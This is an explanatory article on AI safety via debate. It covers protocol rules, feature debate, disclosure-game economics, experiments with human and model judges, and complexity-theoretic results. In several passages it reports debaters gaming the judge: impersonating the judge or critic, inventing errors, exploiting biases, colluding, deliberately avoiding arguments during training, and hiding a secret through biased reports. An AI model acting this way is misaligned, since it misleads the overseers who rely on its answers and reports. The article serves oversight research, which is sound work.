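# Rules of AI debate: turn order, relevance, repetition and loss conditions for truthful debaters

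## The debate game and the rules a designer can set

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that the supervisor cannot answer or check alone. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue about a question before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and the winner earns a reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate*. Researchers have since modelled it mathematically, tested it with human judges and used it to train language models. Their results depend heavily on the protocol, the rules for who speaks when, what a speaker may say, when the debate stops and who wins.

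### Why a judge would want a debate

Developers already train AI systems on human approval. A person rates an output, and the system learns to produce more of whatever scored well. This works as long as the person can tell good work from bad. A person who can't do a backflip can still see whether a simulated robot has done one. But an answer can contain a mistake that the rater can't spot. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, give the example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Its makers could not have trained it by asking experts to approve each move, because some of its moves looked wrong to experts. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, consider AI research questions that would take a person 5 to 15 days of work.

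One remedy is to have a second AI system point out mistakes in the first one's answer. But the criticism may also be mistaken, and it may be no easier for the judge to check than the answer. So the two systems need to take turns replying to each other until they disagree about something small enough for the judge to check. Similarly, a novice who could not assess a single move in a game of Go can still count the score at the end.

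The proposal rests on Irving and colleagues' assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If they are right, a debater that lies will tend to lose, and a system that learns to win debates will learn to tell the truth. They treat this as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting.

### One debate from question to verdict

In the basic game, two debaters see a question and each states an answer (the answers may be the same). They take turns making brief statements up to a limit. The judge then reads the whole exchange and names the winner. Each debater tries to maximize its chance of winning.

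Suppose the question is where the judge should go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped here would side with Bob. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. The judge had not thought of that and now leans towards Alaska. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. In the version in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), the debater for Alaska can think of nothing to add, and the judge chooses Bali.

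Neither debater listed the advantages of the two places, such as Bali's beaches or the pleasant Alaskan summer. A full case would be a large tree of points and counterpoints, and the debate followed only one branch. The judge can still learn something about the rest of the tree, because Alice chose the branch. A good debater would have used a stronger objection than the passport if she had one, so if Alice is good at debating, the failure of her best objection is evidence that the others would have failed too. This evidence is weaker if Alice is a poor debater, because she may lose without using a winning argument.

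The vacation debate contains no outright lie. As an example with a lie, Irving and colleagues describe a game in which two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge does not. Alice says, truthfully, that a small rectangle is centred on the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, says it is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, and Bob now needs a second lie to protect the first. Eventually they disagree about a single pixel, which Alice is allowed to reveal, and she wins. OpenAI's announcement of the proposal, *AI safety via debate* (2018), reports that the honest player tended to win when staff played this informally. They usually had to slow down the judge's requests for information to give the liar a fair chance, since a detailed lie takes effort to construct.

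Later experiments give the bet mixed support. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about little-known technologies, and arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Human judges picked the right answer 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards, which is still not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two options. Hearing a single adviser argue for one answer did not help them (51.3% before, 48.8% after). AI judges were less consistent. With no belief planted beforehand, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall could be due to chance.

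Debaters can also exploit judges' weaknesses. In the experiment in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), 119 of 188 judges sided with the debater who exploited a cognitive bias. Of the 8 judges who based their decision on inconsistencies in a debater's story, only 2 sided with that debater. Eight judges are too few to settle much, but the pattern fits the theory, in which inconsistencies expose a liar.

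The debaters' ability also matters. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate on code and logic problems, with a proposer who offers an answer and a critic who attacks it. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Debate for training and debate for answering

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models rather than as a procedure for answering each question. The debaters improve by playing against copies of themselves, with the judge's verdicts as rewards. After training, the model can give a user its opening answer without an opponent or a judge.

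Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to play both proposer and critic on competition-style mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. In a blog post of the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that they keep only the proposer's first response at deployment. The critic exists to make the reward accurate. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney and accept that it may lie, provided its pressure makes the proposer's first response correct.

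A lying critic matters more when debate is used to answer a question directly, because the judge's verdict is then the answer. Brown-Cohen and Kenton see another difficulty with using debate to check a finished system. The verdict is informative only if both debaters try as hard as they can to win, and two systems that already share a hidden aim could collude to fool the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton would therefore train the models by debate first, and only then run occasional full debates to catch bad behaviour.

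Carro and colleagues did no training, so their figures show whether reading a debate helps a judge, but not whether months of reward for winning debates would improve a model's answers. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tries to address the second question with best-of-N, a stand-in for training that uses less compute. The group samples many answers and critiques from a model and keeps those the judge scores highest.

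### What a designer can and cannot set

Kovařík and Carey divide a debate into the parts a designer can choose and the parts that come with the problem. The table lists the six parts a designer can choose, alongside the choices Kenton and colleagues made in their basic two-turn debate.

| Rule | What it settles | Choice in Kenton and colleagues' experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Question and legal answers | What the debate is about and which answers are valid | A mathematics problem; the proposer gives one final answer |
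| Language | The form that statements take | Free text, with each debater's private reasoning hidden |
| Permitted moves | What a debater may say at each point, given what came before | One solution, then one critique |
| Stopping condition | When the debate ends | After the critique |
| Checks | Which test the judge makes before deciding | No outside check; the judge model reads the exchange |
| Rewards | How the result turns into a score for each debater | The proposer gets the share of eight judge votes in its favour, and the critic gets the rest, less a penalty for long critiques |

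A designer can build some of these rules into software but has to leave others to the judge. A program can block a debater from repeating the same string of words and can end the debate after a fixed number of rounds. A judge has to decide whether a debater is making an old point in new wording, and whether to end the debate because nobody has anything relevant left to say. For this reason, Kovařík and Carey treat the judge as part of the rules rather than as a third player. Replacing the judge can change the game, because a new judge may interpret "relevant" differently.

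The second group, which they call the debate environment, consists of the possible states of the world and their probabilities, the questions and answers that exist, the measure of how far an answer is from the truth, and the checks that are possible. If the question is which restaurant to visit, the distance from the truth might be how dissatisfied the diner would be with the meal, and one possible check is to compare two menus. The designer can decide whether the judge looks at the menus, but cannot create a check that reveals how dinner will taste.

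Small choices within the first group can decide the outcome. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues without a word limit, the critiques kept getting longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favored longer critiques. This stopped with limits of 50 to 150 words. They think such judge hacking, where a debater wins more often by exploiting the judge without being right more often, will probably happen by default unless the rules restrain the players.

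### Zero-sum games, equilibrium and best play

Debate as Irving and colleagues define it is a zero-sum game: whatever one debater gains, the other loses. If the first debater's score is *u*, the second's is −*u*. (Kenton and colleagues gave one side *r* and the other 1 − *r*, which adds up to one instead of zero and leaves the incentives the same.)

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither debater can do better by changing only its own strategy. Best play means following such a strategy. The two opening moves of the vacation debate show how this could favour the truth. Suppose the judge can reliably rank any two destinations, Alice names one first, and Bob may answer with another. If Alice names anything but the best destination, Bob can name a better one and win, so she can win only by naming the best. She has this reason to name it even if she doesn't value honesty, as long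 as she expects Bob to exploit a worse answer.

In a two-player zero-sum game, a given player's expected score is the same in every equilibrium and is called the value of the game. Kovařík and Carey use this to split a debate into two stages, choosing answers and then arguing over them. For any pair of opening answers, the debaters can work out the score each can expect from the argument that follows if both play their best. Choosing an answer then means choosing a row or column in a table of known payoffs, and the designer can check whether the best choice is the true answer.

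Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, instead of making them compete. They rejected this because nobody has a definition of honesty that the judge could apply, and the debaters might agree on consistent lies. Kovařík and Carey describe the resulting bargain as "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me". However, *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) proves that opposed debaters can be worse than cooperating ones when the aim is to learn from them, though this does not remove the danger of collusion. It also finds that learning through debate is brittle when the verifier, which plays the judge's part, gives noisy feedback.

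A theorem about best play also doesn't show that training will find it. Irving and colleagues worried about a cycle in which both debaters become honest, forget how to expose lies because they get no practice, and the first to lie again wins. Buhl and colleagues add that a model might deliberately avoid trying certain winning arguments so that training never reinforces them. Their safety argument separately requires that training has come close to equilibrium, and they say nobody yet knows how to guarantee this. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports experiments on a related game in which one side makes claims and the other estimates their probability. The players settled into degenerate strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information.

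### Measuring whether the truth prevails

Theorists use debate error, the distance between the winning answer and the true answer. If the answer is a number between 0 and 1, a winning answer of 0.5 has an error of 0.2 when the truth is 0.7. For a question with right and wrong answers, the error is 0 if the winning answer is right and 1 if it is wrong. Kovařík and Carey call a debate truth-promoting if the error is zero under every equilibrium and in every state of the world that could occur. If the largest possible error is some small number ε, the debate is ε-truth-promoting. They also define a less strict version that averages over worlds. They apply both versions mostly to feature debate, a mathematical model in which each move reveals the true value of one feature of the world.

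Experimenters cannot compute best play for a language model, so they measure accuracy instead. Judge accuracy, which Carro and colleagues report, is the share of debates the judge decides correctly. The accuracy of the proposed answer is the share of questions the proposer answers correctly, whatever the judge decides. This matters more for training because users will see the proposer's answer. In the DeepMind experiment, it peaked at 74.7% under debate, compared with 72.6% when the judge rewarded the proposer with no critic present and 77.3% when the reward came from the true answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the true answers.

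The debaters' win rate can rise while their accuracy falls, so it is not a reliable measure of accuracy. Without a critic, the proposer's reward from the judge kept rising after its accuracy had begun to fall. Midway through training, nearly all of its solutions contained passages impersonating the judge or the critic. Arcadia Alignment similarly found that, on programming problems, keeping the answers that scored best with the judge alone raised the win rate but lowered accuracy.

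Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose a fourth measure, which looks at incentives directly. Run the protocol once with a debater arguing for the true answer, and note the probability *p*<sub>true</sub> that the judge then gives to that answer. Run it again with the debater arguing for the false answer, and note the probability *p*<sub>false</sub> that the judge gives to the false one. The agent score difference is

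log *p*<sub>true</sub> − log *p*<sub>false</sub>.

If the judge believes the debater with probability 0.8 when it argues for the truth and 0.6 when it argues for the falsehood, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. The two probabilities need not add up to one, because they come from separate runs. A positive difference means the debater does better by arguing for the truth, and zero means it has no reason to prefer the truth.

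This measure and judge accuracy can move in opposite directions. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues imagine a protocol, OpenTrust, in which a model picks whichever answer it likes and the judge always believes it. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so a judge who believed it would be right just as often. Suppose OpenTrust replaces a debate in which the judge is right 80% of the time and the true side scores better on average. Judge accuracy rises by more than ten percentage points, but the agent score difference falls to log 1 − log 1, which is zero, because a lie would score as well as the truth. The accuracy is high because the model happened to be truthful already, and the protocol would do nothing to keep it truthful.

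The agent score difference also has a weakness, because an experimenter can compute it only by telling a model to argue for the false answer. A model that lies on instruction may behave differently from one that lies for its own reasons.

The judge's accuracy can also fall without the proposed answers becoming less accurate. In one run, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge and instructed both debaters to mislead it. The critic invented arithmetic errors throughout training, and the judge believed them and was less accurate than in ordinary debate. The proposer soon ignored its instructions and solved the problems, and its answers reached roughly the same peak accuracy as in ordinary debate.

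## Debaters who can state only true facts

A debater who never says anything false can still defend a wrong answer, because it chooses which facts to tell the judge. If two debaters disagree about whether a used car is worth its price, one can truthfully mention the new tyres, the low mileage and the careful previous owner, and never bring up the cracked engine block. Unless the other debater mentions the crack, the judge will overvalue the car.

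True statements can mislead language models too. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) arranged true fragments of news into social media feeds that hinted at a rumour without stating it. Of the 14 models they tested, 12 accepted the rumours more than 65% of the time. One feed placed a police officer near the start of the 2015 attack on Charlie Hebdo and later reported his death. The posts didn't give the order of the deaths, but a model with no opposing debater to point this out concluded that he had been the first victim.

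Truthful debaters are also the simplest case for studying the rules. If the wrong answer wins when nobody can lie, the cause must be which facts the debaters stated and how the judge interpreted them.

### Feature debate step by step

Kovařík and Carey built feature debate to study this case. A world is an endless list of features, *w*<sub>1</sub>, *w*<sub>2</sub>, *w*<sub>3</sub> and so on, each a number between 0 and 1. If the world is a photograph, the features might be the brightness of its pixels. The correct answer to the question is the value of some function *f* of the features, and this value is also between 0 and 1. For a yes/no question, 1 means yes and 0 means no.

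The debate then runs as follows.

1. Chance picks a world. Both debaters see all of it. The judge sees none of it but knows how likely each world was.
2. The debaters state their answers, *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub>, at the same time.
3. A coin toss decides who argues first. The debaters then take turns, and on each turn a debater picks a feature that nobody has revealed yet and reveals its true value.
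4. After *N* turns each, the judge works out the expected value of *f* given the 2*N* features it has seen. Call this final belief *b*.
5. Debater 1 receives |*b* − *a*<sub>2</sub>| − |*b* − *a*<sub>1</sub>|, and Debater 2 receives the same amount with the opposite sign.

Each debater's score is the distance between its opponent's answer and the judge's final belief, minus the distance between its own answer and that belief. If Debater 1 answers 0.9, Debater 2 answers 0.4 and the judge ends at 0.8, Debater 1 receives 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. The formula leaves out the true answer because the judge doesn't know it.

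The judge updates its belief by Bayes' rule without arithmetic errors, but it treats the facts as if nobody had selected them. When a debater shows it two good reviews of a restaurant, it reasons as though it had drawn them at random. In other respects it is better than a real judge. The order of the facts does not affect its final belief, whereas *JANUS* (2026), a study of how language models distort true information, cites experiments in which the order of arguments and the precision of numbers changed people's interpretations.

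### Why the best answers follow the judge's belief

Once both answers are on the table, the debater with the higher answer wants *b* to be as high as possible and the other wants it as low as possible. This is so whichever of them is closer to the truth. If both argue as well as they can, *b* ends at one of two values, depending on who goes first:

*L* = max<sub>*i*<sub>1</sub></sub> min<sub>*i*<sub>2</sub></sub> … max<sub>*i*<sub>2*N*−1</sub></sub> min<sub>*i*<sub>2*N*</sub></sub> *b*

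*H* = min<sub>*i*<sub>1</sub></sub> max<sub>*i*<sub>2</sub></sub> … min<sub>*i*<sub>2*N*−1</sub></sub> max<sub>*i*<sub>2*N*</sub></sub> *b*

*i*<sub>1</sub> is the feature revealed on the first turn, *i*<sub>2</sub> the feature revealed on the second, and so on. *L* is the final belief when the first speaker pushes it up and the second pushes it down. *H* is the final belief when they swap directions. *H* is never below *L*, because the second speaker has the advantage of replying last.

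Kovařík and Carey prove in Lemma 8 that the best answers are exactly those between *L* and *H*. Suppose *L* is 0.3 and *H* is 0.5, and Debater 1 answers 0.9 while Debater 2 answers 0.4. If Debater 1 speaks second, it can raise the belief to 0.5 and receives 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3. If it speaks first, the belief ends at 0.3 and it receives 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5. The average is −0.4, which matches the 0.4 distance from its answer to the interval. In general, Debater 1's expected reward is the distance from *a*<sub>2</sub> to the interval minus the distance from *a*<sub>1</sub> to the interval. The published proof halves both distances, which appears to be a slip, but the lemma holds either way. A debater can't change its opponent's distance, so it does best by choosing an answer inside the interval, where its own distance is zero.

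The debate error can then be as large as the distance from the true answer to the farther end of the interval. With the same interval and a true answer of 0.8, the debaters could settle on 0.3, an error of 0.5. They would have no reason to answer 0.8, even though both know it is correct.

### Whether a lie would pay

Kovařík and Carey leave false statements out of the model because lying is a bad move if the opponent can point out the lie and the judge can test and penalize it.

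The judge can check one feature per debate. Suppose Alice gives a false value for the seventh feature. Bob objects, the judge checks it, and Alice receives −1, the lowest possible reward. She could not have done worse by telling the truth, so the lie gained her nothing. One check is enough even if she tells ten lies, because Bob needs to expose only one of them.

In the cat-or-dog game, Irving and colleagues let each player make claims about any number of pixels but reveal only one. If Bob doesn't use his pixel to contradict one of Alice's claims, he in effect admits that she is right.

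This argument requires that Bob know the true value and get a chance to object, even when Alice lies on the last turn. False accusations must also carry a penalty, or Alice could use up the judge's only check by falsely accusing Bob of lying. Above all, the judge must be able to check the disputed fact. Irving and colleagues point out that two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody ever reveals it. The argument therefore applies well to single features but hardly at all to a claim such as "this policy is fair".

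### A true claim that loses

A debater defending a true claim can lose badly even when neither debater can lie. Suppose a machine has to pass *K* safety tests, and each feature records the result of one test as 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure. The judge considers each test equally likely to be a pass or a failure, independently of the rest. The claim under debate, which is true, is that the machine passed all of them.

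Alice argues for it and has *N* turns, so she can reveal *N* passes. Bob spends his turns on features that have nothing to do with the tests. The judge is left with *K* − *N* tests it knows nothing about, and gives each a one-half chance of being a pass. It therefore ends with the belief

*b* = (1/2)<sup>*K* − *N*</sup>.

With five tests and two turns each, *b* is (1/2)<sup>3</sup>, or 1/8. A third turn would raise it to 1/4 and a fourth to 1/2. Alice could prove the claim only with five turns.

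Speaking order doesn't matter here, so *L* and *H* are both 1/8 and the only best answer is 1/8. The true answer is 1, so the debate error is 7/8. If Alice answers 1 and Bob answers 1/8, she loses 7/8. So a debater that wants to win will answer 1/8, and the judge will see two truthful, well-informed debaters agree on an answer that is badly wrong.

Kovařík and Carey call questions like this unfair, because one side needs a longer argument than the other. If the claim had been false, Bob could have refuted it by revealing one failed test. To prove it true, Alice has to reveal all five tests, and Bob only has to avoid helping her. In other examples they give, a debater uses true facts to stall until the judge runs out of patience.

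### What a sceptical judge would infer

The judge in this example overlooks why Bob spent both his turns on irrelevant features. If the machine had failed any of the five tests, Bob would have revealed the failure and won. A judge who considered this would conclude that the machine had not failed any test, and would be certain of the claim.

Economists have studied judges of this kind for decades in models called disclosure games. In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Milgrom describes a salesman who has several pieces of data about his product. He can report or conceal each one but can't misreport any, perhaps because of truth-in-advertising laws. He earns more when the buyer buys more. The buyer knows this and can tell when he is withholding data.

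Milgrom proves that the salesman will disclose everything that matters to the buyer's decision, provided she always acts in her own interest given what he reports. Suppose quality runs from 1 to 10 and the buyer takes silence to mean average quality. A salesman whose product is a 10 would then do better to prove it. The buyer should therefore take silence to mean 9 or less, which gives a salesman with a 9 a reason to prove that too. The same reasoning continues down the scale until silence means a 1, so no salesman gains by staying silent.

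A second version of Milgrom's model is closer to feature debate, because the buyer can take in only some of the facts. In equilibrium, the salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that each unreported fact is no better than the worst reported one.

The same reasoning applies to the safety tests, where the judge's conclusion depends heavily on whether Alice has an opponent. If Alice speaks alone and shows two passes, a sceptical judge knows that she would have done this whenever the machine had passed at least two tests. Of the 32 possible combinations of results, 26 include at least two passes, and only one has five. The judge should give the claim a probability of 1/26, which is lower than the naive judge's 1/8. When Bob takes part and reveals no failure, he rules out the other 25 combinations.

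| How the judge reads the facts | Who speaks | Belief in the true claim |
|---|---|---|
| As if nobody selected them | Alice and Bob | 1/8 |
| As selected by someone who wants to win | Alice only | 1/26 |
| As selected by someone who wants to win | Alice and Bob | 1 |
| As selected, with a one-in-ten chance that Bob doesn't know the results | Alice and Bob | 2/7 |

Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that a sophisticated and well-informed decision maker may not need competition. Competition is generally not enough for an unsophisticated decision maker, although it can help a great deal when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

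Alice's and Bob's interests are completely opposed, yet the naive judge still ends at 1/8. This is partly because the debate is limited to two turns. With five, Alice could show everything and the judge would not need to be sceptical. But when a debate is too short to show everything, the result depends on what the judge assumes about how the facts were selected. A judge who assumes that nobody selected them learns nothing from Bob's silence. The vacation debate relied on the opposite assumption, that Alice had chosen her best objection.

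But scepticism works less well when the judge is unsure what a debater knows. In the last row of the table, a one-in-ten chance that Bob doesn't know the test results cuts the judge's belief from certainty to less than a third, because his silence may only mean that he had nothing to say. Rappoport (2025), in *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*, proves that a speaker always prefers the listener to think he has less evidence, because the listener then infers less from what he leaves out. He cites a study in which jurors who knew more about forensics were less likely to convict on the same evidence. This is a problem for AI debate, because a judge needs debaters who know more than it does, but may then have little idea of what they know.

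Full disclosure can also break down when disclosing a fact is costly. In a debate with few turns, every fact has a cost because it takes the place of another. Adding debaters may not help. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) show in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that when disclosure is costly, a listener can be worse off with more speakers.

*Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) explains that the full-disclosure result also relies on a listener who can adjust her action slightly with every small change in her belief. Milgrom's buyer can do this by buying slightly more or less. A judge who only names a winner can't, so a debater who is already ahead gains nothing by revealing another favourable fact.

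### The digit experiment of 2018

In their original paper, Irving and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits, to test debate limited to true facts. Two debaters saw the whole image. One had to claim that it showed the true digit, and the other had to claim a false one. They then took turns revealing one pixel at a time to the judge, a small neural network, until it had seen four or six. They could choose the pixels but could not lie about them. The debater whose digit the judge found more likely won.

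The researchers had trained the judge beforehand on pixels picked at random. Like the judge in feature debate, it therefore made no allowance for selection. From six random pixels it identified 59.4% of the digits, and from four it identified 48.2%. In the debates, an opponent trying to mislead the judge chose half of the pixels, and the true digit still won 88.9% of the time with six pixels and 85.2% with four. (These figures are for debates in which the liar had to commit to one false digit at the start.)

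This was a demanding test because Irving and colleagues counted an image as a loss for the truthful debater if an opponent could win with any of the nine false digits. They also gave the debaters full access to the judge and let them simulate 10,000 continuations before every move, so the play was probably close to the best possible. The truthful debater did much better than in the safety-test example because a few well-chosen pixels can often identify a digit, whereas no two tests can establish that a machine passed all five.

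The lies that worked were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this was probably a side effect of letting debaters reveal only pixels that were part of the written digit. This rule didn't allow either side to lie about pixels, but it kept the honest debater from using its best evidence, such as a blank spot where an 8 would have a line.

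### Hidden stories and verified quotes

Later experiments used quotations instead of pixels. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), debaters received a science fiction story that the judge could not read, along with a question about it and two possible answers. Most of the debaters came from New York University's debate team. They could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the software certified as word for word. Only the quotations had to be accurate, and debaters could say whatever they liked about them, so the experiment tested true evidence rather than fully truthful debaters.

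In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment with language models as debaters. A program checked each quotation against the story and marked it as verified or unverified, and the researchers told the judge to trust only the verified ones. Both teams compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and is wrong half the time.

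| Experiment | Debaters | Judges | Accuracy without help | With one adviser | With debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | About 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Debate beat the single adviser in three of the four comparisons. In the other, where GPT-4 debated for human judges, the difference was too small to support a conclusion. Michael and colleagues partly attribute this to GPT-4's poor debating. It quoted less than half as much new text per round as the human debaters, and about a third of the text it quoted in debates was repeated.

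More true evidence did not by itself make judges more accurate. Human advisers working alone quoted more of the story per round than human debaters did, but their judges were wrong more often. Michael and colleagues reviewed the mistakes, about 25 in each condition. In 52% of the mistakes with a single adviser, the judge had failed to get key evidence from an adviser arguing for the wrong answer, and there was no opposing debater to present it.

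The mistakes in debates had other causes, and in 46% of them the honest debater had failed to present important evidence when it was needed. Similarly, Khan and colleagues found that with language models, the most common cause of error was a weak argument from the correct side, usually because it had chosen poor quotes. Better debaters might make fewer of these mistakes. When Khan and colleagues selected the models' arguments for persuasiveness, judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate with a single adviser. But better debaters would also defend wrong answers better, and Michael and colleagues warn that their dishonest debaters may have missed winning strategies.

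The human debates also give some evidence on whether lying helps a debater win. Michael and colleagues did not tell judges to punish lies, but judges usually decided firmly against a debater caught in an obvious one. They were sometimes wrong to do so, either because the dishonest debater had persuaded them that the honest one had lied or because the honest debater had misread the story. In at least one debate, the honest debater deliberately lied because it seemed the best way to win. A rule that a debater loses if caught lying would have punished the correct side in cases like these.

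Khan and colleagues say that their results apply only where debaters can give the judge verified evidence. Without it, the debater with the wrong answer could make up a story in which that answer is correct, and the judge could not tell. They also note that their debaters' only advantage over the judge was access to the text. A debater that also reasons better than the judge might select facts in ways that neither the judge nor a weaker opponent would notice.

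### Assigned and chosen sides

In all of these experiments, the researchers assigned each debater an answer to defend, whereas debaters in the basic game choose their own. Irving and colleagues saw this choice as an advantage over a courtroom, because no debater has to argue for something false and so the training does not explicitly teach deception.

Debaters in the digit experiment were assigned sides because this makes the results easier to interpret. If the honest debater beats every possible liar, honesty is the best strategy, and a debater free to choose would choose it. Assigning sides is even more useful with people, who might otherwise both prefer to tell the truth, leaving no way to test whether lying helps a debater win.

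The two arrangements can look very different when the truth is hard to defend. In the example of the five safety tests, if the designer assigns Alice the answer 1 and Bob the answer 0, Alice loses by 3/4, and a designer who knows the correct answer can see that something has gone wrong. If the debaters choose their own answers, both answer 1/8, so neither loses and the result looks like a consensus. Their agreement therefore shows which answer they expect to win with this judge. Whether that answer is also true depends on the question, the number of turns and how the judge treats silence.

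Assigning debaters to sides can also make debate look worse than it is. If an honest debater loses because it picked the wrong quotation, the result counts as a win for the false answer, even though a more skilful debater might not have chosen to defend that answer.

### Honest debaters with a hidden aim

So far the measure of success has been whether the right answer wins. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater can win with the right answer and still use its choice of facts for another purpose. Suppose the question is whether a bridge is unsafe, and it is. There may be many true arguments for this, and a debater that also wants the judge to blame the maintenance crew can choose the ones that suggest neglect. The judge then reaches the correct verdict but also blames the crew, a conclusion that was not part of the question and that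 no opponent had a reason to contest.

A correct answer can carry extra information. Suppose a program has to find one marked item in a long list, and a hidden fact determines whether a quarter or three quarters of the marked items are in the second half. If the program searches at random, every item it returns is a correct answer, but the half the item came from is a clue to the hidden fact. A program with access to the fact can make the clue stronger by searching one half more often than the other, while still returning only correct answers.

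Holland and colleagues then prove a version of this for an existing debate protocol. Alice and Bob go through a long computation one step at a time. At each step Alice reports the probability that the next bit is a 1. Bob can challenge any report he thinks is too far off, and the judge then checks it by sampling. Alice also knows a hidden fact, either +1 or −1, and shifts every report by a small amount Δ in that direction.

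If Δ is small enough, Bob has no grounds for a challenge and Alice's chance of winning hardly changes. The limit is 1/(16*d*), where *d* is at least 150 and grows with how sensitive the computation is to small errors. But the small shifts add up over the debate's *T* steps, so the information in its record about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to Δ<sup>2</sup>*T*, until the record contains most of the information there is about that fact.

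This channel appears to be slow. With *d* at 150, the limit on Δ is 1/2400, and Δ<sup>2</sup>*T* reaches 1 only after nearly six million steps. The theorem does not specify a constant factor, and somewhat larger shifts might also escape challenge, so the real figure could be much lower. Alice's reports in this proof are slightly false, though within the tolerance that the rules allow, whereas the debater in the bridge example says only true things. Holland and colleagues ran no experiments, so it is unknown how far trained debaters would do either.

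As a partial remedy, they also propose letting Bob challenge a pattern of reports as well as a single one. He can object if Alice's reports over the last *W* steps have been off in the same direction on average. A longer window lets him catch a smaller bias, down to about 1/(*d*√*W*). With this rule, an Alice who reports without bias on a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while one who keeps up a detectable bias wins less than 1% of the time. However, the judge has to do more checking, and the rule catches only a bias that stays in the same direction. If Alice shifted some reports up and others down according to a pattern that a later reader knew, the average error could stay near zero and the hidden fact could still reach that reader.

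## Turn order and the advantage of speaking last

In feature debate, a coin toss decides who argues first, because the debater who argues second also gets the last word. Replies are the main reason to hold a debate, since they let each side expose what the other left out or got wrong. But when the debaters take turns, nobody can reply to the final statement.

### What each extra turn adds

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies questions by how much time or memory they take to answer, to describe the value of replies. In their model, the judge is a program that makes no mistakes and runs in polynomial time, which means that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. The debaters have no such limit.

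Without debaters, this judge can answer the yes/no questions that a program can answer in polynomial time (the class P). With one speaker, Alice, the judge can answer the questions in NP, for which every true "yes" has a short proof that is quick to check. For example, working out whether a very large Sudoku puzzle has a solution may take an extremely long time, but if Alice fills in the grid, the judge can quickly check the rows, columns and boxes.

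Some claims have no obvious short proof, such as the claim that a certain move in Go wins against every defence. To test that claim, the judge needs Bob to choose a defence. Alice is right if there is a move for her such that, for every reply by Bob, there is an answer that still wins, and so on. Each extra turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to this condition.

| Statements in the debate | When Alice wins under best play | Questions the judge can settle |
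|---|---|---|
| None | The judge works out that the answer is yes | P |
| One | There is a statement by Alice that convinces the judge | NP |
| Two | There is a statement by Alice that convinces the judge whatever Bob replies | Σ<sub>2</sub>P, one level above NP |
| A number that grows polynomially with the question | "There is" and "for every" alternate until the end | PSPACE |

PSPACE contains every problem that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. It includes all of NP and is thought to be much larger. Irving and colleagues show that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which best play in a polynomial-length debate gives the right answer.

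They use the example of counting primes to show how replies save the judge work. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes up to 16, when there are only six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She must also say how many are in each half of the range. She truthfully puts four between 1 and 8, so she has to claim three between 9 and 16, where there are two. Bob picks that half. Alice then claims one prime between 9 and 12 and two between 13 and 16, and Bob picks the second group. She claims one in 13–14 and one in 15–16, and he picks 15–16. Finally, she has to say which of the two is prime. She says 15, and the judge finds that it is 3 × 5.

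Bob made three choices, and the judge added a few small numbers and checked one candidate. Doubling the range adds only one more choice, so a range of about a billion numbers needs 29. If Alice had announced the total and nobody had replied, the judge would have had to do the counting.

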